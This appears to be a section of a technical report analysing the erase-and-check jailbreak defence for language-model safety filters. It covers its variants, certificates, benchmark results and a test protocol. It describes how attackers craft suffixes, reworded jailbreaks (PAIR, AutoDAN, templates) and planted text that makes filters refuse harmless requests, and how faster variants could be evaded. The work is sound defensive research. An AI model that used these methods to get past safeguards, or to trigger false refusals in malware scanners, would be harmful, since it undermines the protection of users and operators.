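Kumar and colleagues saw little reason to worry about attacks that get harmless prompts rejected. Later work describes several ways people other than the user could carry out such attacks.

*LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2024) studied attackers who alter the template that an app wraps around each message, for example by exploiting a software flaw or persuading people to install a bad template. A search program found short additions, often 30 to 40 characters long, that don't look obviously harmful. With full access to Llama Guard 3, the attack made the filter block 98.8% of harmless requests when the addition was at the end, 94.4% when it was at the front, and 83.5% when it was at a random position. It worked best on short requests. The original Llama Guard was less vulnerable than its successors, which suggests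 that its developers had not been testing for this problem.

Attackers who could only send queries did less well. They blocked up to 87% of requests on Llama Guard 3 but at most 15.5% on GPT-4o, which was relying on its own safety training rather than serving as a separate filter. Additions found on Llama Guard 3 worked on GPT-4o in only 0.7% of cases. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about current filters.

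Erase-and-check offers no protection against this attack. It checks the full prompt, so any addition that makes the filter flag that prompt also makes the defence reject it. Erasing the addition restores the user's harmless request, but one flag is enough for rejection. Zhang and colleagues tried existing defences that alter the prompt or add protective text. These reduced the attack's success, but with some versions the filter detected less than 30% of harmful prompts and flagged more than 10% of harmless ones.

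No defence can give the same kind of guarantee in both directions. Let P be a harmful request and Q a harmless one, each with at most d tokens, and put Q directly after P. The combined text is P with a block added at the end, so a guarantee for harmful requests requires the defence to reject it. It is also Q with a block added at the front, so a guarantee for harmless requests requires the defence to accept it. The average prompts in Kumar and colleagues' data have about 16 and 14 tokens, so a budget of 20 is already enough for this conflict. (The argument is worked out here.)

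Other attacks plant text in documents. Many systems search a collection of documents for passages related to a user's question and give them to the chat model. *Hoist with His Own Petard* (2025) describes how planted text in such a collection can trigger the model's safety measures, so that it refuses ordinary questions. *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (2026) develops documents meant to cause refusals in several different models. These documents can't trigger erase-and-check if it examines only the user's message, although they may still affect the chat model. Examining only the user's message doesn't help if the planted text is in an email that the user pastes in, or in a template that the attacker has altered on the user's device.

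Criminals have used the idea too. In June 2026, Tom's Hardware reported on malware containing a code comment that asked for biological and nuclear weapons. An AI scanner that refuses to read past the comment never reaches the harmful code further down. Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) says that conventional detection methods still work against it. In August, Markovic's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (2026) reported a similar fake request in a malicious script. WeLiveSecurity's *GuardBreaker* explains that the scanner's refusal could help the attackers.

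In these cases, whoever wrote the text wants it rejected, contrary to what Kumar and colleagues assumed. None of the cases involved erase-and-check, but a scanner protected by it would have the same weakness. When a rejection prevents a scanner from analysing a file, the scanner should treat the file as suspicious and pass it to another tool.

An attacker may not need to cause a filter error to get harmless prompts rejected. Anthropic documented a test string that made its Claude models stop with a refusal, so that developers could check how their software handled refusals. In *Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, Frichette describes how others could use the string to block a service, and says that Anthropic had fixed this by May 2026.

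### Choosing the budget from an allowed false-alarm rate

A builder should test the defence on a random sample of harmless messages from the system's own traffic, without shortening long messages. Difficult cases need separate tests, because a random sample may contain only a few of them.

| Test case | Example | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Long prompts | A pasted report with a request to summarise it | Errors that add up over many checks |
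| Quotations | A threatening message with a question about how to respond | Rejections that the guarantee requires |
| Negations | "Never" or "do not" before a harmful instruction | The same, when the deletion removes the negation |
| Safety questions | "Which cleaning products are dangerous to mix?" | A filter that reacts to single words |
| Innocent compounds | "Bath bomb", "bomb shelter" | Rejections caused by deleting one word |

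The procedure could then run as follows.

1. Decide what share of harmless messages the system may reject, and set a separate limit for each type of difficult case.
2. For each harmless prompt, run the checks in order of the number of tokens erased, up to the largest budget under consideration. Record the number at which the filter first raises a flag, counting a flag on the full prompt as zero.
3. For each budget d, count the prompts whose recorded number is d or less. These are the false alarms at that budget, so a single run gives the result for every budget.
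4. Calculate an upper confidence bound for each rate, and take the largest budget whose bound is within the limit.
5. Read the flagged text behind each false alarm to find out which of the two causes was responsible.

Suppose the limit is 1% and the sample has 1,000 prompts. The false alarms in this example are hypothetical, and the bounds were calculated for this report.

| Erase budget | False alarms in 1,000 prompts | 95% upper bound |
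|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.47% |
| 5 | 2 | 0.63% |
| 10 | 4 | 0.91% |
| 20 | 9 | 1.57% |

Of these budgets, the builder would choose 10. The builder can try several budgets on the same sample without weakening the 95% confidence, because a larger budget never produces fewer false alarms. But retraining the filter on the test prompts would weaken it, so the builder would then need a new sample. A sample of 120 prompts would be too small to establish this limit, even with no false alarms.

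A budget of 10 isn't enough if the system has to withstand attacks of 20 tokens. The builder's options then depend on the flagged texts. If most of the nine are harmless, a better filter may lower the false alarm rate, but the builder has to measure its detection rate again. If most are harmful, the builder has to accept more false alarms, cover fewer positions or settle for the smaller budget.

A second model could overrule the defence and let some harmless prompts through, but the guarantee would then depend on that model's judgement. Asking the user to rephrase a rejected prompt keeps the guarantee, because the new wording goes through the same checks. The person asking about the bath bomb, for example, could write "fizzy bath ball" instead.

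## Checking fewer reduced prompts

Checking fewer reduced prompts saves time and makes false alarms less likely, but the defence may skip the one that matches the original request. Kumar and colleagues propose three variants that carry this risk and have no certificate. Another approach, worked out later in this section, erases slightly more tokens than the attacker added and keeps a weaker certificate.

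Critics often object to the amount of computation the method needs. *Adversarial Suffix Filtering* (2025), which proposes a different defence, calls erase-and-check "exponentially computationally intensive", which is true of subset erasing but not of suffix erasing, where a budget of 20 requires only 21 filter calls. The difference matters because Kumar and colleagues report results for their variants only against suffixes, where the full procedure already needs little computation.

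### RandEC: checking a random sample

RandEC, short for randomised erase-and-check, works as follows against suffixes.

1. Run the filter on the full prompt, and reject the prompt if the filter flags it.
2. List the reduced prompts made by erasing the last 1 to d tokens.
3. Pick a fixed share of them at random (the sampling ratio) and run the filter on those.
4. Reject the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

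Kumar and colleagues tested this in 2024 with their DistilBERT filter, an erase budget of 20, and suffixes of up to 20 tokens. With a sampling ratio of 0.3, the method detected more than 90% of the attacked prompts in under 0.03 seconds each. At that ratio it checks the original prompt and six of the 20 reduced prompts, so it calls the filter seven times instead of 21.

RandEC can't add false alarms, because it checks only texts that the full procedure would also check. As the ratio approaches one, RandEC becomes the full procedure.

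Below that, RandEC still gives a weak guarantee. If the suffix has between 1 and d tokens, exactly one reduced prompt is the original request, and the chance of drawing it equals the sampling ratio. With a ratio of 0.3, RandEC detects at least 30% of attacks on requests that the filter recognises, whatever the suffix (calculated here). This gives little protection against an attacker who can try again. If the filter flags only the original request and the defence draws a new sample each time, the attacker has a 97% chance of getting through within three attempts.

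### Why a 30% sample finds over 90%

If the filter flagged only the original request, a 30% sample would catch about 30% of attacks. The measured rate is three times as high, so the filter must also flag other reduced prompts. The table shows how likely a sample of six is to include at least one flagged text. (The figures are calculated here.)

| Flagged texts among the 20 reduced prompts | Chance that a sample of six includes one |
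|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 2 | 52% |
| 3 | 68% |
| 4 | 79% |
| 5 | 87% |
| 6 | 92% |

A detection rate above 90% means the filter flags more than five of the 20 texts on average. When the suffix has 20 tokens, each text contains the whole request and between 0 and 19 of the attacker's tokens, so the filter must be flagging several texts that still contain part of the attack.

This makes sense because the team searched for tokens that made the filter pass the complete attacked prompt, without favouring tokens that still worked after the defence had cut some off. Removing the end of such a suffix often breaks it. An attacker who knew about RandEC could search for a suffix that also works when shortened, which could lower detection towards 30%.

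The results for the other two variants come from the same attacks, which were built against the filter without any erasing step. All three detection rates therefore apply to attackers who don't know about the defence.

### GreedyEC: erasing the most suspicious token

GreedyEC uses the filter's scores as well as its verdicts. The DistilBERT filter gives each text a harmful score and a safe score, which add up to one, and flags the text if the harmful score is higher.

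1. Run the filter on the full prompt, and reject the prompt if the filter flags it.
2. Make one copy of the prompt for each token, with that token missing, and score every copy.
3. Keep the copy with the highest harmful score, and reject the prompt if the filter flags that copy.
4. Otherwise, repeat steps 2 and 3 on that copy, up to a fixed number of times.

With nine steps, GreedyEC detected over 94% of prompts with suffixes of up to 20 tokens, in under 0.06 seconds per prompt. It misclassified fewer than 4% of harmless prompts, compared with fewer than 2% for full suffix erasing.

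Nine steps erase at most nine tokens, so the procedure can't have recovered the original request from a prompt with a longer suffix. When it succeeded on such prompts, it must have removed enough of the attack for the filter to work again, which is further evidence that the suffixes were fragile.

The number of filter calls is roughly the number of steps times the length of the prompt. Nine steps on a 35-token prompt need up to 280 calls (calculated here), which would take about 0.8 seconds at the three milliseconds per text estimated earlier. The reported time is much shorter, probably because the software scored the copies in batches or stopped early on most attacked prompts. Harmless prompts go through all nine steps, so a builder should time them separately.

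GreedyEC has no certificate, and adding steps doesn't make it equivalent to full subset erasing. Suppose the request is A B C and the attacker adds x and y, either of which is enough to fool the filter. Deleting only x or only y barely changes the harmful score. If deleting C raises the score slightly more, GreedyEC deletes C and continues from A B x y. It can then no longer reach A B C, which subset erasing with a budget of two would have checked. Attackers who know the filter's scores can look for tokens that cause GreedyEC to delete parts of the original request instead of the inserted tokens.

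This method can delete tokens from anywhere in the prompt, so the builder doesn't have to guess where the attacker's tokens are. The computation it needs grows far more slowly than with subset erasing. It also never rejects a harmless prompt that subset erasing with the same filter and a budget of nine would accept, because subset erasing would check every text that this method checks.

### GradEC: searching with gradients

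Subset erasing can be described as a search for a mask that leaves text the filter flags. A mask has one entry per token, where 1 means "keep" and 0 means "erase". Trying every mask takes too long, so GradEC lets the entries take any value between 0 and 1 and improves them gradually.

The filter represents each token i as a list of numbers, ωᵢ, called an embedding. GradEC multiplies each embedding by its mask entry and looks for the mask that minimises

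Loss(f(m₁ω₁, …, mₙωₙ), harmful), where mᵢ = 1/(1 + e^(−zᵢ)).

Here f is the filter, and the loss gets smaller as the filter's output gets closer to "harmful". The formula for mᵢ keeps each entry between 0 and 1 for any zᵢ, so the program can adjust the z values freely. At each step, it calculates how a small change in each z value would affect the loss (the gradient) and changes the values to reduce the loss.

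A half-erased token doesn't correspond to any text, so at every step GradEC rounds each entry to 0 or 1, replaces the erased tokens with a padding token that the filter is trained to ignore, and converts the result back into text. If the filter flags that text, GradEC rejects the prompt.

After up to 100 steps, GradEC detected 76% of prompts with suffixes of up to 20 tokens, in under 0.4 seconds each. The rate may be lower partly because a good fractional mask can become a bad one after rounding. The search can also stall where small changes no longer help. GradEC needs access to the filter's internals, so it can't be used with filters available only as an online service.

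The formula also puts no limit on how many tokens the mask erases. In a long harmless message, GradEC could keep only a few words that happen to form a harmful request. Kumar and colleagues do not report a false-alarm rate for GradEC, so a builder would have to measure it.

### When the faster variants are worth using

| Variant | Setting | Attacked prompts detected | Average time | Harmless prompts rejected |
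|---|---|---|---|---|
| RandEC | 30% of reduced prompts | over 90% | under 0.03 s | no more than the full procedure |
| GreedyEC | 9 steps | over 94% | under 0.06 s | under 4% |
| GradEC | 100 steps | 76% | under 0.4 s | not reported |

For suffixes of up to 20 tokens, there is little reason to use any of these methods. The full procedure needs 21 filter calls, or about 0.06 seconds at three milliseconds each. With the same DistilBERT filter, it is guaranteed to detect all 120 harmful test prompts under any such suffix. RandEC saves a few hundredths of a second, and GreedyEC may not save any time.

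The variants would be more useful against blocks and scattered tokens, where the full procedure is slow. RandEC would still have to check many texts, because it checks a fixed share of a very large number. For subset erasing with a budget of three on a 35-token prompt, 30% is about 2,150 texts. Checking a small fixed number is faster, but a sample of 20 would include the exact deletion only about 0.3% of the time (calculated here). Jeong and colleagues' weak results with 20 random deletions are consistent with this low chance.

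GreedyEC is the most promising of the three for scattered tokens, because nine steps on a 35-token prompt need only a few hundred calls. But it needs testing against attacks designed to mislead it.

None of the variants helps against the fluent jailbreaks that Pratap and colleagues studied, which have no added tokens to remove.

### Covering several blocks with one window

An attacker can similarly make an image classifier mislabel a scene by putting a small printed sticker, called an adversarial patch, anywhere in it. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) defends against this by covering parts of the image with masks. Trying every mask position would take too long, so it uses masks slightly larger than the patch and moves them several pixels at a time.

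They prove that if masks of length m are moved s positions at a time, one of them will fully cover any patch of up to m − s + 1 positions. This works because a patch that starts too late for one mask to cover it starts within the next mask. The last mask has to sit at the very end of the image to leave no gap there.

The same rule works for window erasing. The following scheme moves each window three tokens at a time through a 35-token prompt and covers inserted blocks of up to 20 tokens. (The scheme and all the figures about it in this section are worked out here. No published test of it on language models is known.)

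| Window length | Block lengths it handles | Windows needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1–3 | 11 |
| 8 | 4–6 | 10 |
| 11 | 7–9 | 9 |
| 14 | 10–12 | 8 |
| 17 | 13–15 | 7 |
| 20 | 16–18 | 6 |
| 23 | 19–21 | 5 |

The total is 56 reduced prompts instead of 510. With the full prompt included, the defence makes 57 filter calls instead of 511, which would take about 0.2 seconds instead of 1.5.

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) calculates the smallest number of masks that can cover every position along a line. A similar argument shows that the first row of the table can't be improved. A three-token block can start in 33 places in a 35-token prompt, and a five-token window can cover at most three of them, so at least 11 windows are needed.

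Suppose the request is A B C D E F G H and the attacker inserts x y z after D. The five-token windows start at the first, fourth and seventh tokens of the attacked prompt. The second window covers D x y z E, so erasing it removes the whole attack along with D and E, leaving A B C F G H.

One long window would need even fewer checks. A 23-token window moved four tokens at a time covers every block of up to 20 tokens with four checks. But if the attacker added a single token, erasing it with this window would also delete 22 tokens of the request. Using several window lengths keeps the loss to between two and four tokens.

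A builder can choose a different compromise by changing how far the windows move and adjusting their lengths to match.

| Tokens moved at a time | Most request tokens lost | Checks, 35-token prompt | Checks, 1,000-token prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary window erasing) | 0 | 510 | 19,810 |
| 2 | 2 | 125 | 4,955 |
| 3 | 4 | 56 | 2,310 |
| 4 | 6 | 30 | 1,240 |

On long prompts, moving the windows s tokens at a time cuts the number of reduced prompts to check by a factor of about s², because the defence checks fewer positions and fewer window lengths.

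### What the weaker certificate requires

Ordinary window erasing guarantees that the filter will check the original request, whereas covering windows guarantee only that it will check the request with two, three or four neighbouring tokens missing. The attacker can choose which ones, because the position of the inserted block determines which tokens the defence deletes with it.

A request therefore has a certificate if the filter flags it both when it is complete and when any run of two, three or four tokens is missing. For a 15-token request, that means testing 40 texts. The certified accuracy is the share of harmful requests that the filter flags in every test. The evaluator has to run these tests only once for each version of the filter, so they don't slow down the defence in use.

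Many short requests will fail. For example, if each word is one token and the attacker adds two tokens to the end of "Write a tutorial on how to make a bomb", the last five-token window deletes them together with "make a bomb". This leaves "Write a tutorial on how to", which a good filter should pass. The filter may still flag the text left by another window, but this can't support the certificate, because each of those texts contains some of the attacker's tokens or has lost even more of the request.

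The 2023 filters are badly suited to this because Kumar and colleagues set both up to let sentence fragments pass. That doesn't weaken the ordinary certificate, but it would probably lower the certified accuracy with covering windows.

Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) found the same difficulty with traffic signs. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, they applied PatchCleanser to two normally trained classifiers and could certify only 1.7% and 4.8% of the signs. The symbol that distinguishes one sign from another is usually in the middle, where a single mask can hide it. With the smaller classifier, they could not certify any of the 651 speed-limit signs in the test, because signs for 30, 50 and 80 look alike without their numbers.

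Training on masked signs raised the certified accuracy to 53.5% and 60.0%. The defence lowered accuracy on signs without patches by only 0.6 and 2.4 percentage points.

A builder could similarly train a filter on harmful requests with short runs of tokens missing. But removing tokens may make a request harmless, whereas masking the number on a speed-limit sign doesn't change the sign's correct label. The training should therefore include only shortened requests that are still harmful, and the builder would have to accept that some requests have no certificate. Longer requests that mention the harmful goal more than once are more likely to have one.

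### What the image defences add

For images, too, using fewer and larger masks lowers certified accuracy. Xiang and colleagues cut the average time per image from 672 to 79 milliseconds by using fewer masks. The share of images with a certificate fell from 62.2% to 44.3%, but accuracy on normal images hardly changed. When Lyu and colleagues tripled the width of their masks, certified accuracy fell from about 76% to 62%. A developer who tests covering windows only on unattacked prompts could therefore miss most of the loss in certified accuracy.

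Xiang and colleagues also used several mask shapes, and showed that six are enough to cover all the thousands of possible rectangles up to 1% of an image's area. They certified 49.8% of 500 test images against an attacker who could use any of those rectangles, compared with 68.2% when the attacker could use only a square.

PatchCleanser needs a second round of masking because it has to name the object in the image correctly. One mask will hide the patch, but it isn't known in advance which one, and the attacker may control the answers for all the others. PatchCleanser therefore adds a second mask to the images that gave a minority answer, and accepts that answer only if it stays the same wherever the second mask goes. Erase-and-check doesn't need a second round because it rejects the prompt after any flag, whether or not the flag is right.

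Image defences that only detect attacks are closer to the any-flag rule. *PatchGuard++* (2021) moves a mask over the features that a classifier extracts from an image, and raises an alert if any masked version gives a confident answer that differs from the original. *Minority Reports Defense* (2020) uses a mask of 7 by 7 pixels against a patch of 5 by 5. By the rule above, that mask could move three pixels at a time, but the defence moves it one pixel at a time, so nine positions hide the whole patch. It then looks for a cluster of matching answers.

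A version of erase-and-check could similarly reject a prompt only when the filter flags several neighbouring reduced prompts. That might remove isolated false alarms, but the certificate would then depend on the filter flagging several incomplete versions of each harmful request.

### Scattered tokens and a mixed scheme

Erasing a few extra tokens can also speed up subset erasing. Suppose the defence divides a 35-token prompt into 18 groups: 17 neighbouring pairs and one single token. Any three inserted tokens, however scattered, lie in at most three groups, so the defence can erase every choice of up to three groups. That takes 987 checks instead of 7,175, and the request loses at most three of its own tokens. With six inserted tokens, the number of checks falls from about two million to 31,179, but the request can lose up to six of its own tokens.

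The missing tokens can be far apart here, so an attacker could place an adversarial token next to each of the request's most important words and cause the defence to delete all those words. The evaluator would have to test every request with those combinations of tokens missing, and few short requests are likely to pass.

Covering windows are easier to justify as an addition to exact checks. For the 35-token prompt, a builder could erase every length from 1 to 20 tokens at the front and at the end, and use covering windows for the middle. After removing duplicates, this takes 85 filter calls, including the full prompt. A single block of up to 20 tokens at either end would then have the full guarantee, which depends only on the filter recognising the complete request. For blocks in the middle, the guarantee would apply only to requests that the filter still flags with a few tokens missing.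 The builder should report the share of such requests as a separate certified accuracy.

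## Testing the defence against recorded attacks

The certificate applies to the procedure as described, but the program that implements it may skip a deletion, divide the text in an unexpected way or pass the filter the wrong string. Tests can find such faults. They can also show how the defence handles attacks that the certificate doesn't cover, and how it affects the whole system. An attack on the whole system succeeds only if the filter accepts the prompt and the chat model then gives a harmful answer.

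If a deterministic filter flags a request but the defence accepts the same request after an attack that the certificate covers, the program has a bug. If the attacker reworded the request, acceptance shows only that the filter missed the new wording. Most published tests include both kinds of attack, so their results need to be separated by kind before they can be used to judge the certificate.

### JailbreakBench

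*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) contains 100 harmful requests in ten categories, with recorded prompts from four attacks that try to make a chat model answer them. The first is Zou and colleagues' suffix attack. The second, PAIR, uses another language model to keep rewriting the request until the chat model answers. The third puts the request into a popular hand-written template, and the fourth combines a template with tokens found by random search.

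The team tried these prompts on four chat models: Vicuna-13B, Llama 2 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Erase-and-check had an erase budget of 20 and used Llama Guard as its filter. The team compared it with a perplexity filter and with the method from *SmoothLLM* (2023), which votes over randomly altered copies of a prompt. Llama-3-70B judged whether each attack had succeeded.

The table gives the attack success rates, except for the four combinations of attack and model in which no attempt succeeded even without a defence.

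| Attack | Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Perplexity filter | Erase-and-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix | Vicuna | 80% | 4% | 3% | 17% |
| Suffix | Llama 2 | 3% | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| Suffix | GPT-3.5 | 47% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| Suffix | GPT-4 | 4% | 4% | 0% | 2% |
| PAIR | Vicuna | 69% | 55% | 69% | 0% |
| PAIR | GPT-3.5 | 71% | 5% | 17% | 2% |
| PAIR | GPT-4 | 34% | 19% | 30% | 1% |
| Hand-written template | Vicuna | 90% | 73% | 90% | 1% |
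| Random search | Vicuna | 89% | 68% | 88% | 24% |
| Random search | Llama 2 | 90% | 0% | 73% | 25% |
| Random search | GPT-3.5 | 93% | 4% | 61% | 8% |
| Random search | GPT-4 | 78% | 56% | 70% | 10% |

Chao and colleagues judged erase-and-check the most solid of the three defences, but its best results are against PAIR and the hand-written template, two attacks its certificate doesn't cover. It did worse than the other two defences against suffixes on Vicuna, even though it was designed to stop suffix attacks. Those attacks succeeded 17 times in 100 against erase-and-check (95% interval 11% to 26%) and 4 times in 100 against SmoothLLM (2% to 10%; both intervals calculated here), so the difference between these two defences is probably real.

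In other tests, the defence failed less often against suffixes. Jeong and colleagues' suffix erasing, also with a budget of 20, stopped every suffix attack, and Ji and colleagues recorded no successful attacks on Vicuna or Llama 2. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* also reports no successful attacks on those two models, but a success rate of 10.3% on Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 19.4% without the defence.

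The GPT results are weak evidence about any defence. PAIR prompts are fluent, so a perplexity filter should hardly affect them, and on Vicuna it made little difference. On GPT-3.5, however, their success rate fell from 71% to 17% with the filter. It was 21% and 18% with two other simple defences in the same benchmark, replacing some words with synonyms and removing words that aren't in a dictionary. Such different methods are unlikely to have had nearly the same effect, so OpenAI had probably changed the model after the team recorded the attacks. Chao and colleagues report that the suffixes' success rate on the GPT models fell to about 5% after they released the prompts, and they attribute the drop to safety patches.

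The synonym defence also shows how easily recorded prompts stop working. It replaces each word with a probability of 5% and has no safety filter, yet no attack succeeded against it more than 24% of the time, compared with a maximum of 25% against erase-and-check. An attack tuned to one exact wording can fail after almost any change, so a low success rate for recorded prompts doesn't show that a defence would withstand an attacker who can adjust the prompts.

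Chao and colleagues took every test prompt from an attack on an undefended model. They call this possibly the simplest type of evaluation and say it gives only a lower bound on what a determined attacker could achieve. Their benchmark's documentation lists testing a defence with recorded prompts alone as an unsuitable use.

### What the judge read

The certificate depends on a filter that reads the reduced prompts. Chao and colleagues call Llama Guard a "jailbreak judge", but the instructions they print for it are to read a user's message and a chat model's answer, then decide whether the answer is unsafe. An answer that agrees to help but contains no harmful material counts as safe.

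The paper doesn't specify what erase-and-check passed to this judge. If the defence used the printed instructions, it probably sent each reduced prompt to the chat model and had Llama Guard assess the answer. This is an inference from the paper, not from the program, but it would explain the odd pattern in the results.

When the defence erases the whole suffix from a suffix attack on Vicuna, the chat model receives the plain harmful request and will often refuse it. The judge labels the refusal safe, so the check that the proof relies on does not flag the prompt. The defence can still catch the attack if some partly erased suffix continues to work and the judge recognises the harmful answer. A fluent attack, such as a PAIR prompt, may keep working after it loses its last few words, which gives the judge many harmful answers to flag. The defence would then catch fluent attacks more easily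 than suffixes, as it did on Vicuna.

A filter that checked only the prompts would have to behave very strangely to produce the same results. If the suffixes stayed within the budget, it would have missed at least 17 plain requests while catching every reworded prompt from PAIR. A suffix could have exceeded the budget if the defence's tokenizer split it into more than 20 tokens, but this seems unlikely to explain all 17.

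The theorem still holds when the filter is a chat model combined with a judge. The guaranteed level is then the share of plain harmful requests that the chat model answers and the judge flags. A safer chat model refuses more of these requests, so its guarantee is weaker, and the level is close to zero for a model that refuses nearly all of them. This is a good reason to have the filter classify prompts directly.

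Llama Guard was also a poor judge of answers. Chao and colleagues compared six judges on 300 prompt-answer pairs that three experts had labelled. Llama Guard missed 60.9% of the harmful cases, while Llama-3-70B missed 5.5%. Repeated checks can partly make up for a weak judge, because one flag is enough.

None of the results in the table therefore measures certified accuracy. The near-zero rates for PAIR and the template show how well this judge recognised reworded attacks over many attempts, and they would not necessarily carry over to another filter. The 17% doesn't refute the theorem, because the benchmark gives no detection rate for the same requests without suffixes.

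### The audit of August 2026

Pratap and colleagues tested six defences, including erase-and-check, on six more recent open models of 14 to 35 billion parameters, which they ran on a local workstation. Their 100 attack prompts came from more than 40 public sources and used role-play, invented personas, hypothetical scenarios and similar framings. Erase-and-check erased up to 10%, 30% or 50% of each prompt from the end, or about 40, 118 or 198 tokens on average. Llama Guard 3 labelled the chat models' answers, and three people checked a sample of its labels.

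| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, erase-and-check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0% | 11% |
| Phi-4 14B | 24% | 20% |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 56% | 43% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0% | 0% |
| Mean | 13.33% | 13.16% |

The mean with the defence was 13.16% at all three depths. Pratap and colleagues predicted before looking at the data that erasing more wouldn't help, since these prompts have no separate attack tokens to remove. The audit therefore tests only the suffix-erasing version of erase-and-check, on prompts its certificate doesn't cover.

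The audit also reports results that a correct program could not produce. In 283 of the 1,800 records, the filter labelled every erased version of the prompt unsafe. Under the any-flag rule, the defence must reject all 283 prompts, yet the audit counts 91 of them as jailbreaks that the defence missed. Pratap and colleagues mistakenly describe the certificate as a majority vote, but that doesn't explain the discrepancy, because a majority vote would also reject all 283.

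The rises on Gemma, DeepSeek and OLMo are just as hard to explain. Erase-and-check either passes a prompt on unchanged or stops it, so it can't make a model answer a prompt that the model would otherwise refuse. Chat models can give different answers on different runs, which may explain small changes but probably not DeepSeek's rise. If the true rate were the same in both runs, the chance of all 11 successes falling in the defended run would be about one in 2,700 (calculated here).

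The most likely explanation for the 91 cases is that the program recorded the filter's verdicts but scored the chat model's answer regardless. This would also explain why the success rate was identical at every depth. If so, both columns in the table come from runs of undefended models that differed in some other way, perhaps in the settings or the exact text sent.

The published totals allow a rough correction. A success rate of 13.16% across 1,800 records means 237 successful attacks. Removing the 91 that the defence had to reject leaves 146, or 8.1% of the records (calculated here). By this estimate, erase-and-check would have stopped more than a third of the successful attacks. This is still poor protection, and any other fault in the program would also affect the estimate.

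The 146 remaining cases support the audit's main point, because the filter labelled every version of those prompts safe and the chat model gave a harmful answer. Overall, the filter flagged only 15.7% of the records, although every prompt in the collection was a jailbreak. A filter that recognised more of these jailbreak framings would have done better with or without the erasing step.

### Adaptive tests of erase-and-check

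An adaptive attack searches for prompts that succeed while the defence is running. *SmoothLLM* calls this the gold standard for evaluating robustness. Two published comparisons include adaptive attacks on erase-and-check, by Ji and colleagues in 2024 and in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* in 2026. Both use PAIR. Ji and colleagues also used an attack called AutoDAN, which improves hand-written jailbreaks by repeated variation and selection. (It is a different method from the AutoDAN of Zhu and colleagues.)

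The table shows how often attacks succeeded against erase-and-check.

| Comparison | Attack | Model | Recorded prompts | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | PAIR | Vicuna | 10% | 28% |
| 2024 | PAIR | Llama 2 | 0% | 0% |
| 2024 | PAIR | GPT-3.5 | 12% | 12% |
| 2024 | AutoDAN | Vicuna | 2% | 60% |
| 2024 | AutoDAN | Llama 2 | 0% | 24% |
| 2026 | PAIR | Vicuna | 6% | 12% |
| 2026 | PAIR | Llama 2 | 2% | 2% |
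| 2026 | PAIR | Qwen2.5 | 6% | 6% |
| 2026 | PAIR | GPT-3.5 | 8% | 10% |

The AutoDAN results show how much recorded prompts can overstate a defence's strength. On Vicuna, recorded prompts succeeded against erase-and-check 2% of the time, but the adaptive version of the attack succeeded 60% of the time. With no defence, the attack succeeded 90% of the time, so erase-and-check prevented only a third of the successes. It also prevented a third on Llama 2, where success fell from 36% to 24%. Ji and colleagues used 50 requests, so these rates are rough, but the difference between 2% and 60% is far too large to be chance.

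PAIR gained much less from adapting. It makes a limited number of attempts and uses only the system's replies, so its failure is weak evidence of safety. The 2026 comparison left out adaptive suffix attacks because the search for suffixes uses gradients, which its team could not calculate through the defences.

Both comparisons used attacks that rewrite the prompt, so their results depend on the filter. Kumar and colleagues searched for added tokens, but only against their filter. No published adaptive test appears to leave the request intact and search for added tokens against the complete erasing procedure. The proof makes such a test largely unnecessary for the full procedure against attacks within its budget, but the test is badly needed for attacks slightly over the budget and for RandEC, GreedyEC and GradEC, which have no such proof.

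Tests of other defences offer models for this work. To attack a system that doesn't allow gradients, *SmoothLLM* searches for suffixes on a close substitute that does. These suffixes were no stronger than ordinary ones. *Gradient Cuff* (2024), which presents another jailbreak detector, describes adaptive versions of three attacks. In every test, the detector was set to refuse 5% of harmless prompts, so it couldn't look stronger just by refusing more. The adaptive suffix attack had little effect, but adaptive PAIR cut the detector's refusal rate for attacks on Vicuna from 69.4% to 35.6%. The paper also confirms that the adaptive attacks changed the quantity the detector measures. Without that check, a failed attack might only mean that the search hadn't worked.

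### A test protocol

A builder can test the erasing step before choosing any attacks. (The protocol is this report's own proposal, apart from the practices credited to others.)

1. **Replace the filter with a stand-in that flags only one exact text, a chosen request.** Insert harmless marker words in every covered arrangement and run the defence. It should reject every prompt, because one check should recover the request exactly. For a 15-token request, this takes 21 prompts for suffix erasing with a budget of 20, 321 for window erasing with the same budget, and 969 for subset erasing with a budget of three (calculated here). A real filter could hide a missing deletion by flagging some other version, but the stand-in can't.
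2. **Repeat the test without spaces around the marker words.** Any prompt that the defence now accepts shows where tokens merge and the certificate doesn't apply.
3. **Restore the real filter and run it on the plain requests.** This gives the certified accuracy and a list of the requests that the certificate protects.
4. **Run the attacks in the table below, and record the verdict on every version of each prompt.** These records show whether the full prompt or a reduced one raised the flag, and so how much the erasing step adds to the filter.
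5. **Store the chat model's answer to each attack prompt once, with no defence.** Count a success only if the stored answer is harmful and the defence accepts the prompt. The success rate then can't rise above the undefended one, as it did in the 2026 audit.

| Attack | Construction | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Within budget | 1 to d added tokens in covered positions | Accepting a request on the protected list reveals a fault |
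| Just over budget | d + 1 tokens, then gradually more | Shows how quickly detection falls beyond the guarantee |
| Other positions | The same tokens at the front, in the middle, at both ends and scattered | Shows the cost of covering too few positions |
| Reworded | PAIR prompts, role-play and templates | Measures the filter on wording the certificate doesn't cover |
| Several messages | A request split into harmless-looking parts | Shows whether the system needs a check on whole conversations |
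| Adaptive | A search against the complete defence | Looks for weaknesses that recorded prompts can't reveal |

These rules assume a deterministic filter. With a randomized filter, a single accepted prompt proves nothing, so the builder has to run each prompt many times and compare its rejection rate with the plain request's.

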